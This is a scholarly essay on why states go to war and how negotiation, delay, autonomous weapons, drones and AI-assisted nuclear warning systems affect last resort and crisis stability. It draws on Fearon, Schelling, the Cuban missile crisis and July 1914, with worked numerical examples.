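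The result applies only to a single dispute, and only to statements about resolve that have no direct consequences for the government making them. Fearon notes that such statements can be more credible if states deal with each other often enough to care about their reputations. Governments also discuss other things, such as which of their demands matter most and what they might accept instead.

Another reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war but at least one will have an incentive to break it later. This can happen when one state is growing stronger. Suppose the disputed land yields one unit of income a year and both states value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so the land is worth 10 units in all. A war would cost A 1.5 units and B 2. B has a 40 per cent chance of winning now, so war is worth 4 − 2 = 2 units to it. From next year B's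 chance will be only 30 per cent, so war will be worth 3 − 2 = 1 unit to it, and A will give it just enough to match that, which is 0.1 units a year. Even if A gives B all of this year's income, B gets one unit now and later income worth 0.9 units today. That total of 1.9 is less than the 2 units B can expect from attacking now.

A permanent 30 per cent share would be worth 3 units to B and leave A with 7, and both would prefer that to war. But nothing would stop A from demanding more once it was stronger. B attacks because it fears having to accept a worse settlement later, even though neither side has misjudged the other.

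A promise cannot solve this problem, but negotiators can sometimes change the terms so that less depends on trust. They can add inspections, or the rising state can give up part of what is making it stronger. The problem is worst when the two sides are disputing a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused partly because they thought he would use them to press for more. A similar problem arises when striking first brings a large advantage, because neither side can rely on the other's promise to wait.

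Fearon's last reason for war is that some stakes are indivisible. He finds it the least convincing of his reasons, and it is the one negotiators can do most about. Two princes cannot both sit on one throne, but their backers can trade money or concessions on another issue. They could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the stakes cannot be divided, because a lottery with the same odds as the war would give each side the same chance of winning without the destruction. The loser would still have to honour the result, which brings back the commitment problem.

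### How the advice changed in October 1962

Negotiation and delay also have uses outside Fearon's model, and the Cuban missile crisis shows several of them. Kennedy's advisers started out close to war. At their first meeting about the missiles, transcribed in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* (1996), Rusk described two courses, either a sudden strike or a slower build-up that would alert the allies and give Khrushchev a chance to give in. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, thought the sudden strike less likely to bring a Soviet response, because a public build-up would force Moscow to threaten retaliation. Near the end Kennedy said, "We're certainly going to do number one", meaning an attack on the missiles. Bundy then asked whether he had definitely decided against a political approach.

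If Kennedy had had to give an order that day, he would probably have ordered the strike. He also had to ask how many missiles the United States had in Turkey. There were about fifteen, and eleven days later they became part of the settlement.

The delay gave officials time to develop alternatives. In Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the Pentagon left the morning meeting to study an air strike, while Rusk's department looked for a way to act quickly without surprising the allies and perhaps losing their support. By 20 October the president had a written plan for each course, and the strike looked much less attractive. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) give McNamara's estimate that the strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, and that the Soviets could fire some of the others.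 McNamara expected the Joint Chiefs' plan, which involved 800 sorties, to kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. Rusk said that a sudden strike had no support in law or morality.

McNamara preferred a blockade followed by negotiations, and he accepted that the United States might have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy. Bundy, General Taylor and the Joint Chiefs still wanted the strike. Kennedy chose the blockade, partly to test Soviet intentions. He expected to know within a day or two whether work on the missile sites had stopped, which would help him decide what to do next.

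None of these changes came from negotiating with Moscow. According to a photograph caption in Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), when the president met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 18 October, he did not reveal that he knew about the missiles. Time and argument within the government improved the advice in the first week. A state can have that time to deliberate without holding talks, and can lose it even while talks are under way.

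Consultation with allies did less to change the policy. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council* describe a plan on 21 October to send envoys to brief the French, West German and British leaders, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied the next day, and Kennedy remarked that the message contained the best argument for taking no action, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). He then asked for strong arguments to explain why he had to act. Kennedy likewise explained decisions to Congress after he had made them. The expectation of having to justify the policy influenced it more than the briefings did, since one of McNamara's arguments for the blockade was that it would cause the least trouble with allies.

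The extra days also let Kennedy remove a possible source of misunderstanding from his letter to Khrushchev. On 21 October he struck the word "miscalculate" from the draft, because Khrushchev had misunderstood its Russian translation when they met in Vienna.

### What the private channel settled

On 26 October, in a private letter, Khrushchev hinted that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The transcripts in *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) show Kennedy almost alone in taking the new demand seriously. He said the Jupiters were not militarily useful and that most people would see the exchange as "a very fair trade". Bundy and others objected that the United States would appear to be selling out an ally. The public offer made this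 worse, because the Turkish government was bound to reject it.

That evening Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of 26 October in a letter to Khrushchev, and privately had his brother Robert tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be removed too. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, reproduced by the National Security Archive, Robert Kennedy said the withdrawal would take four or five months and the president could say nothing about it in public. He wanted an answer the next day but called this a request, "and not an ultimatum".

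The arrangement gave both leaders a way to back down. Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that he had got something in return for the missiles, and Kennedy could remove the Jupiters without appearing to give in to a threat. In Fearon's model, this was a side payment, and it barely weakened the United States militarily. McNamara had foreseen a week earlier that the United States might have to give up the Jupiters as part of a deal, but the two governments still had to negotiate the timing and a Soviet promise of silence.

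Robert Kennedy also told Dobrynin that the Soviet Union would undoubtedly answer an attack on the missiles somewhere in Europe, and that millions would die. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in a commentary reprinted by the National Security Archive, point out that this weakened the American threat. It may also have made his wish for a settlement easier to believe, because he was admitting how much his government had to fear, which a bluffer would try to hide.

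Private conversations can garble a message too. Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy had mentioned unreasonable generals who were "itching for a fight". Khrushchev later remembered being told that the American army might overthrow the president, a story Rusk dismissed.

For years the main American accounts concealed the trade. On 30 October 1962, Robert Kennedy wrote in a *Memorandum for The Secretary of State* that there could never be a deal over the Turkish bases. His posthumous memoir gave much the same impression. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, the presidential adviser who had edited the memoir, admitted that he had cut a reference to the Jupiters from the original diary, which had been "very explicit" that they were part of the deal.

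The cable is good evidence of what Kennedy offered but not of how much the offer influenced Khrushchev, who was also facing a blockade and a possible invasion. Lebow and Stein think the combination of pressure and concession succeeded where threats alone might have failed. That is plausible, but nobody can rerun the crisis without the concession to check.

### How near the talks came to failing

On the afternoon of 27 October, before Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin, a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, killing its pilot. The JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962) show that the president had approved a plan for this four days earlier. If there was clear evidence of a hostile attack, officials expected to recommend "immediate retaliation" against the missile site most likely to be responsible. McNamara could give the order if the president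 was unavailable. But the plan still required one of them to decide, and Kennedy chose to wait.

Kennedy did not intend to wait long. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he said at nine that evening that if the Cubans or Soviets fired on American planes again the next day, the United States should bomb the anti-aircraft missile sites, provided he also knew the outcome of the United Nations' talks with the Russians. He also approved calling up the 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 personnel, that the invasion plan required. Another U-2 had flown over the Soviet Union that day.

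Even Robert Kennedy, who carried the American offer to the Soviets during the Cuban missile crisis, was preparing for it to fail. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Seventh Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records that he wanted to let Soviet tankers through the quarantine to "buy time" for an air attack on Monday or Tuesday. Khrushchev accepted the offer on Sunday, before either date.

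### When delay helps the other side

The supporters of a strike had a serious argument against waiting. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*, General Seth McKee of the Air Force warned that delaying until the missiles were ready could start a nuclear war. On 20 October Taylor repeated that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, this time because the Soviets would soon camouflage them. Sixteen missiles were operational by then, and Kennedy expected about fifty by mid-December.

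The Soviet government had also used diplomacy as a cover. Robert Kennedy recalled in his *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962) that Dobrynin had assured him, some six weeks before the crisis meeting of 23 October, that Cuba had no long-range missiles and would get none. On 27 October the president complained that the Soviets were making proposals so quickly that they formed "a kind of shield" for continued work on the sites. Dillon suspected a stalling tactic. The German chancellor had used a similar tactic in July 1914, when he pretended to go along with a British plan for mediation.

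Taylor was right that delay made a strike harder. On 16 October McNamara had said he would strongly urge against attacking once a missile and its warhead were ready to launch, so each day of waiting weakened the case for an option Kennedy still wanted to keep. But Taylor was wrong to call it the last chance. The blockade kept out further missiles by sea, reconnaissance flights monitored those already there, and American forces stayed ready to attack. Delay is most dangerous when the adversary can use it freely and the other side cannot limit the damage.

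A government worried about this can first try to negotiate a halt to the other side's preparations. On 21 October 1962, Rusk wanted work on the Soviet missiles in Cuba to stop, under United Nations inspection, before the United States began talks. Kennedy made his private offer while the work was still going on, but his first term was that it stop immediately.

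## Whether cheaper force makes war an earlier choice

The bargaining range narrows when a state expects to lose less by fighting, as the territorial example above showed. Critics of autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, make a related argument about domestic politics. They argue that if these weapons replace soldiers, a government that starts a war will lose fewer of its own people and face less anger from voters. It will then have less reason to persist with talks or sanctions, and will turn to force sooner.

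Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russia jams their signals. British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that a human always choose the target.

### Body bags and propaganda

Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, quote the best-known versions of the argument before criticising them. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, wrote in 2008 that the body-bag count is one of the greatest inhibitors of military action, and that fewer body bags mean "fewer disincentives to start wars". He meant the deaths of a country's own soldiers, which worry leaders much more than the deaths of enemy soldiers and foreign civilians.

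The philosopher Peter Asaro applied the point to democracies, where a leader may have to persuade a reluctant public. Estimates of how many citizens will die are central to persuading them, and Asaro feared that robot soldiers would make it easier to "take an unwilling nation into war". Keith Abney, another philosopher, argued more generally in 2013 that autonomous robots promise fewer casualties, which makes war less terrible and so more tempting. The AI researchers Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) have since taken up the argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, adding that this danger requires fewer assumptions about future technology than the danger from superintelligent AI.

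The earlier worked example can show how a leader's incentives might change while the moral requirement stays the same. Suppose the state's own soldiers would account for 2,000 of the 10,000 deaths in an immediate war and 2,200 of the 11,000 in a later one. The leader cares only about those soldiers and the political embarrassment of negotiating, which he considers as bad as losing 300 soldiers. Talks have a 30 per cent chance of success, so to him the expected loss from negotiating is equivalent to 0.7 × 2,200 + 300 = 1,840 soldiers' deaths. This is less than the 2,000 he would lose by fighting immediately, so he negotiates.

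Now suppose that autonomous weapons prevent nine-tenths of the soldiers' deaths. The leader now counts 200 against fighting at once and 0.7 × 220 + 300 = 454 against trying talks first, so he attacks. But the war still kills 8,000 other people if it starts now and 8,800 if it starts later. Counting everyone, fighting at once leads to 8,200 deaths and trying talks first leads to an expected 6,314, so the principle of last resort still requires the talks.

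Without the embarrassment, the leader would negotiate in both cases. Sharkey's argument therefore works best where the alternatives to war, such as a concession that voters would hate, do political damage that better weapons do not reduce.

Less deadly weapons can also give a government good reason to go to war earlier. In the original example, once talks have failed, sanctions that kill 6,000 people are worth trying if their chance of success is above about 55 per cent. With the new weapons, that threshold rises to about 67 per cent, because the war that sanctions might prevent is less deadly. A government that skipped sanctions with a 60 per cent chance of success would therefore go to war earlier than it would have with the old weapons, without violating the least-harm version of last resort.

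### Whose failing is it?

Blanchard and Taddeo reply that last resort is an obligation on political leaders. If leaders go to war without properly considering the other options, the war is unjust, whatever weapons they use and however tempting those weapons were. The fault lies in the leaders' unwillingness to follow the principle, not in the weapon. Whether leaders will follow it is an empirical question, and explaining why states break a rule does not change what they are obliged to do.

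This is a good defence of the principle, but it does not rebut Sharkey's argument. Faster cars may lead to more speeding, even though the speed limit is unchanged and speeding is the driver's fault. Blanchard and Taddeo accept that the feared scenarios could happen, but conclude that *jus ad bellum* is the wrong tool for judging autonomous weapons. Even so, a government deciding whether to buy or ban a weapon has good reason to ask how often leaders will misuse it.

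They also doubt the prediction that autonomous weapons will cause more wars. They argue that nobody has a reliable method for calculating how a weapon will affect a series of future wars, each of which influences the next. They add that the weapons will change what war is, so comparing the number of wars before and after would be misleading. Their first point is a fair warning against confident forecasts. The second is less persuasive, because we could still count the people killed or the countries attacked, whatever we called the fighting.

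In *The Automation of Authority*, the philosopher Donovan Phillips (2021) replies to Heather Roff's argument that autonomous war becomes more likely as it becomes easier to carry out. He argues that if states respect the just-war conditions at all, they will not fight more often because fighting is easier, since last resort still requires them to use diplomacy where it would work. He adds that an impartial AI might even notice peaceful options that humans miss. To the objection that states will ignore the last-resort condition, he replies that the states able to build these weapons are mostly large, stable democracies with plenty of oversight. But Russia and China are also developing such weapons. His reply also assumes that oversight will remain effective, which critics dispute because they think it weakens when force is easier to use.

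Blanchard and Taddeo concede that technology can influence how leaders judge whether war is the last resort. From the 1990s, Western armed forces came to believe that better information and precision would let them win quickly with few losses. The belief that casualties could be negligible became an expectation that they should be. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO bombed from high altitude to protect its aircrews, which shifted much of the risk to civilians. Critics have argued that the war was not a last resort. NATO's aircraft had crews, so a government can be tempted to go to war too early even without autonomous weapons.

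### Do drones make voters more willing to fight?

Most of the evidence comes from remotely piloted drones. These already remove the pilot from danger, so they are a reasonable test of the claim about casualties, though not of anything specific to AI.

In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) showed Americans a mock news story about a planned US attack on al Qaeda camps in Yemen, to be carried out by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, depending on the version. They tested a representative sample of 1,000 adults and another 1,202 people recruited online. In the representative sample, the odds of full support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones, after adjusting for age, party and other characteristics. Respondents supported crewed aircraft about as much as drones, probably because American pilots so rarely die. For all three methods, more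 people favoured the attack than opposed it.

Respondents expected more military casualties with paratroopers than with drones, but they did not think drones were more likely to succeed or to spare civilians. This fits Sharkey's account of why people prefer drones. The effect was modest, though, and Walsh and Schulzke doubt it would often decide whether the country goes to war.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to last resort. Respondents read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants, again with drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half were told that the defence secretary thought the alternatives to American intervention were likely to work, and half that he thought they were unlikely to. Support was roughly 10 to 20 percentage points lower when he thought the alternatives were likely to work, whatever the type of attack. If drones made people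 careless about alternatives, his view should have mattered less to those who read about drones. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones do not create a moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else bears the consequences.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The alternatives in the story were dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops or flying in more Iraqi troops, so the experiment tested whether people would rather let an ally do the fighting, not whether they would rather negotiate. With only about 380 people for each type of attack, the experiment could also have missed a small difference between drones and ground troops.

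Later work casts doubt on the finding that people prefer drones to ground troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that people who read about a drone strike were guessing why the government had chosen drones, for example because the area was especially dangerous for troops. In three new experiments, they led respondents to believe that the weather had determined the choice, and support for drones and ground troops no longer differed.

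Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. Respondents in all three countries preferred drone strikes to traditional operations. Raising ethical objections reduced their support, but telling them that drones protect soldiers made no significant difference. The latter result counts against the casualty argument, although some respondents may have already known that drones protect soldiers.

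Recent studies of autonomous weapons are fewer and less direct. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a preregistered experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in each country, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The experiment measured support for using the weapons, however, and people who dislike a weapon may still support going to war.

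RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model to study the decision to fight when major powers confront each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost of war or raising the political benefits of fighting. Each of these effects is small, and none is certain. The dissertation also tested Russian public opinion and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a military intervention.

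The surveys therefore only weakly support Asaro's fear about unwilling nations. Sharkey's version is harder to test with surveys because it concerns leaders, who may act on a mistaken view of the public. Walsh and Schulzke cite research showing that American policymakers widely believe voters will not tolerate casualties, though the evidence is mixed. A leader who believes this may use drones where he would not have sent troops, whether or not voters would have punished him. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, provides some evidence that officials think this way, citing studies in which US presidents and national security officials were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft.

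### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Losing a drone instead of a crewed aircraft might also help keep a confrontation small. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg tested the difference in seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional state shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an allied country. Four teams lost an unarmed drone, and three lost a similar aircraft and its crew of four. All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the drone teams did.

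If three of the seven teams would have called for strikes regardless of what they had lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed games. The teams' discussions also fit the result. Members of one drone team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator", while an army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams still wanted to deter further attacks, and proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force.

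The crewed and drone games differed in whether anyone died as well as in the type of aircraft, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers and varied what happened to the pilot. On average, officers chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. The players and officers were all American, and elected leaders might respond differently. Lin-Greenberg also reports another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone than a crewed aircraft, which could lead to more incidents.

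In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether that means more wars or fewer depends on the size of each effect. If drones doubled the number of confrontations and halved the chance that each became a war, the expected number of wars would stay the same, but states would use force twice as often.

### Force short of war

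Many drone strikes are too small for most people to call war. *Jus ad vim*, Latin for the right to use force, is a proposed ethics for such cases. Walzer suggested the term for measures like the no-fly zones over Iraq in the 1990s, which used force but did far less damage than a full war. The political theorists Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun then worked out conditions modelled on those for war. A state still needs a just cause and must keep the harm proportionate, but it may use limited force in some situations where a war would be wrong.

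The main danger is that limited force leads to a larger war. Brunstetter therefore proposes a presumption against escalation, which requires a state to avoid limited force that is likely to bring on a war. Neil Renic has questioned how well anyone can predict such escalation. The law is stricter than this ethical proposal, because the UN Charter's ban on force makes no general exception for small amounts.

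MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's remark that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". A new rung could give a government an option short of war, or make it easier to escalate to war. The effect depends partly on what the government would have done otherwise. The quarantine of Cuba took the place of something worse, an air strike that McNamara expected to lead to an invasion.

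Drone strikes have often not replaced a larger military operation. The United States launched hundreds of them in at least seven countries between 2001 and 2016, and Walsh and Schulzke accept that some of the attacks in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia might not have happened without drones. Braun and Brunstetter objected when supporters of drones called them proportionate by comparing them with the bombing of the Second World War. A government can easily make a similar mistake when judging last resort, because a drone strike looks restrained next to an invasion. If nobody was planning an invasion, the government should compare the strike with talks or with doing nothing.

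How the other side responds also matters, and the wargames are less reassuring about this than they first appear. The teams that showed restraint had lost an unarmed machine. A state hit by a drone strike may lose people, which puts it in much the same position as the teams that lost a crew, all of which wanted to hit back. We can learn little about this from the American campaigns, because they were mostly against militant groups that could not respond with an army.

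## Time pressure and crisis stability

Kennedy had nearly two weeks to deal with the missiles in Cuba, and his advisers used the first week to find a better option than an air strike. A government that expects an attack within hours does not have time to do that. If it also believes that striking first would give either side a large advantage, it may start a war that neither side wants. A crisis is stable when neither side has a strong incentive to strike first. AI could change both that incentive and how long leaders have to decide.

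### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational sides that both prefer peace could end up fighting out of fear. He reprinted the paper in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where it begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

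In a simple model of part of the problem, a state loses F if it strikes first, W if the other side strikes first, and nothing if there is no war. If the state believes the other side will attack with probability q, its expected loss from waiting is q × W. It therefore expects to lose less by striking first if q is greater than F/W.

Suppose a state would lose 60 by striking first (F) and 80 by waiting and being attacked (W). The threshold is 60/80, so the state should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 75 per cent likely. If new technology lets it destroy more of the enemy's missiles on the ground, cutting its losses from striking first to 40, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. A state that put the chance of attack at 60 per cent would have waited before and would now strike, even though the enemy has done nothing new. The enemy can work this out too, which gives it more reason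 to strike first.

Protecting the state's own forces and people has the opposite effect. If W fell to 60 while F stayed at 60, the state would gain nothing by striking first, however likely an attack seemed.

Last resort may forbid a strike even where the formula favours one, because F and W include only the state's own losses, not the people its strike would kill. The formula also compares only striking and waiting. With F at 40, W at 80 and q at 0.6, waiting has an expected loss of 48, so striking looks better. But if a phone call to the other government would lower q to 0.4, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 32, and calling would be the best option, provided there is time.

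Schelling found that two states need not become more likely to attack just because each fears the other's fear. In his model, each state has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. If each state has a 20 per cent chance of attacking in this way, both wait. If one state's chance rises above 50 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well. Thinking about the other side's fears leads to an attack only if one state already has a good enough reason to attack.

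Schelling got a different result when he added imperfect warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. For a given amount of money, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. A state that grows more afraid will set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same, so the danger grows at each step even though both states are behaving rationally.

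Schelling concluded that a state can benefit from making itself visibly less able to launch a surprise attack, and that a rich state may do well to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system.

### Mobilisation in July 1914

The start of the First World War is the standard example of military schedules overtaking diplomacy. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. Two days later Tsar Nicholas II, after much hesitation, ordered the whole Russian army to mobilise. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop, and on 1 August it declared war. German generals planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian mobilisation left them less time to do it. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August whether the army could march only against Russia, his chief of staff answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

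Schelling argues in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that railways and army reserves together made mobilisation hard to stop once it had begun. Stopping was also dangerous, because a country that paused to negotiate would fall behind one that did not. And since an army took much the same steps to prepare for defence as for attack, its neighbours could not safely assume it was preparing to defend.

Mistaken beliefs about weapons made this worse. Van Evera (1984) describes a "cult of the offensive" before the war. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, but Europeans believed that attackers had the advantage. Leaders therefore thought that F was far below W when the real difference was much smaller. Misjudging a technology can make a crisis unstable even if the technology itself favours waiting.

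Historians disagree about how much the schedules mattered. In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate whether the First World War was a "war by timetable", in A. J. P. Taylor's phrase. Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military plans overwhelmed a diplomatic process that would otherwise have succeeded. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, sought a settlement, but late, and the continental governments gave remarkably little thought to its possible terms. Trachtenberg adds that the danger of war also pushes governments to compromise, so the military moves did not merely interrupt the talks.

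Dale Copeland goes further. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. He says France and Russia mobilised because they expected war within days, and that the exact order in which they did so hardly matters. Stephen Schuker largely agrees. There is some earlier evidence that German leaders were thinking about timing. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) describes a "war council" of December 1912, at which the Kaiser and his commanders chose to postpone any general conflict until the summer of 1914, when they would have enlarged the army and widened a canal for their biggest warships. However, the council met nineteen months before the crisis, and its decision to postpone a war did not amount to a plan to start one.

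If Copeland is right, Germany faced Fearon's commitment problem, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later, and a few more days of talks would probably not have prevented the war. The case is stronger evidence that mobilisation cut short the last attempts at diplomacy than that mobilisation caused the war.

### How long a nuclear decision takes

In 1914 the great powers measured military delay in days. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes or less. A missile fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan might arrive in a few minutes.

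The leader has only part of that time to decide. Satellites can detect a launch within about a minute, but radars cannot confirm it until the missiles rise above the horizon, and the assessment and emergency conference take more time. The military then needs several minutes to send an order and launch its own missiles from their silos before the warheads land. By common estimates, an American president would have ten minutes at most. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six, which is about how long it took to identify the false alarm of November 1979.

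Nobody could negotiate in that time, apart from perhaps making a single call. But a president has to decide within minutes only if he or she wants to launch the land-based missiles before an attack destroys them, a policy usually called launch on warning. Submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate the next day, so a president who trusts them can wait to see whether the attack is real.

This is why Schelling put so much weight on forces that could survive an attack. He thought a balance in which either side could destroy the other was stable only if both could do so no matter who struck first. In his 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for strategic forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" whenever the warning lights flash. He accepted the uncomfortable implication that weapons able to kill civilians but not to destroy the enemy's missiles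 are less provocative, since their owner gains nothing by using them first.

### What one alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the days without one, or about once every three years. These figures are invented.

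Over 10 million such days there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so a single alarm means about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

A second sensor, equally accurate and fully independent of the first, would repeat only 0.1 per cent of the first one's 10,000 false alarms, or 10. About 98 of the 100 attacks would set off both sensors. If both give an alarm, the chance of a real attack is therefore 98 in 108, or about 91 per cent.

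The jump from 1 to 91 per cent requires the sensors' false alarms to be independent. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second. Then 100 false alarms would appear on both sensors because of a shared cause, and about 10 more by coincidence.

| Evidence | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
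| Two alarms, fully independent | 98 | 10 | about 91% |
| Two alarms, 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 98 | 110 | about 47% |
| Two alarms, half of false alarms shared | 98 | 5,005 | about 2% |

The formula for striking first also applies to launch on warning, if F is the loss from launching at once and W is the loss from holding fire during a real attack. With a threshold of 0.50, two independent alarms would favour launching, but two alarms with even a slight overlap would not. A president who launched when the probability of a real attack was 91 per cent would still have about one chance in eleven of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

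The United States tries to confirm an attack by two different physical methods, such as satellites and radars. In 2024 Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* whether AI needs a similar rule. They suggested using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data to guard against unreliable models and spoofing, in which an enemy feeds false signals to a system.

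Two models bought from different companies could still make the same mistakes. There are too few real nuclear attacks to train on, so developers would have to rely on simulations. If both models learned from the same simulations, they could both misread the same unusual rocket test or cloud formation. If both were built on the same underlying model, they could inherit its mistakes, and an enemy who found a signal that fooled one might well fool the other. A similar danger arises when a single model combines the satellite and radar data, because officers may see one confident assessment instead of two separate observations and miss that the radar shows nothing. In 1983, the lack of radar confirmation helped the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov recognise a false alarm.

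The probability that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 a day, one alarm from the same sensor implies an almost exactly 50 per cent chance of attack. In the earlier example, that is well below the old threshold of 0.75 but right at the new one of 0.50. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous when leaders already expect a war, and in Schelling's model that is also when they will have set their systems to react to weaker evidence.

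### How AI could make a first strike more tempting

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) gives the fullest account of both sides of this question in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Much of it concerns second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States protect this ability mainly by hiding missiles on submarines or on trucks that move around. Drones could watch large areas for the trucks, and software could combine their pictures with other intelligence almost at once. Navies could look for the submarines by placing sensors in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A state that could find its enemy's weapons could hope to destroy them, which would reduce F.

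Horowitz doubts that finding and destroying an enemy's launchers will be easy. An attacker would have to track all of them at the same time, send their positions to its own forces and hit them before they moved, while the enemy tried to hide them. Underwater drones are small, have limited power and communicate poorly through water. Watching even the known routes of British or Chinese submarines would take a vast number of sensors and better batteries, as well as better AI.

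Some arithmetic supports his doubts. If an enemy has 20 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 20 is only 12 per cent. At 99 per cent for each, it rises to 82 per cent. A first strike would look safe only to an attacker that had near-perfect tracking and was sure of it.

The state with the launchers may not find this reassuring, because it cannot see how well its rival's software works. It may fear that the rival overestimates the software, as the generals of 1914 overestimated the offensive. Horowitz expects overconfidence to be most common when a technology is new. A state that fears for its forces may scatter them, hand authority to local commanders or adopt launch on warning, and each step makes an accidental war more likely. So AI surveillance could weaken crisis stability even if it never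 became good enough for a successful first strike.

If AI lets armed forces choose targets and coordinate attacks much faster, a government may fear losing a conventional war, or its capital, before it has made a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz replies that states have long planned for conventional defeat, so the situation would not be wholly new. He accepts that this reply is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share communications systems. An attack meant to disrupt an army's communications could then look like the start of a nuclear strike.

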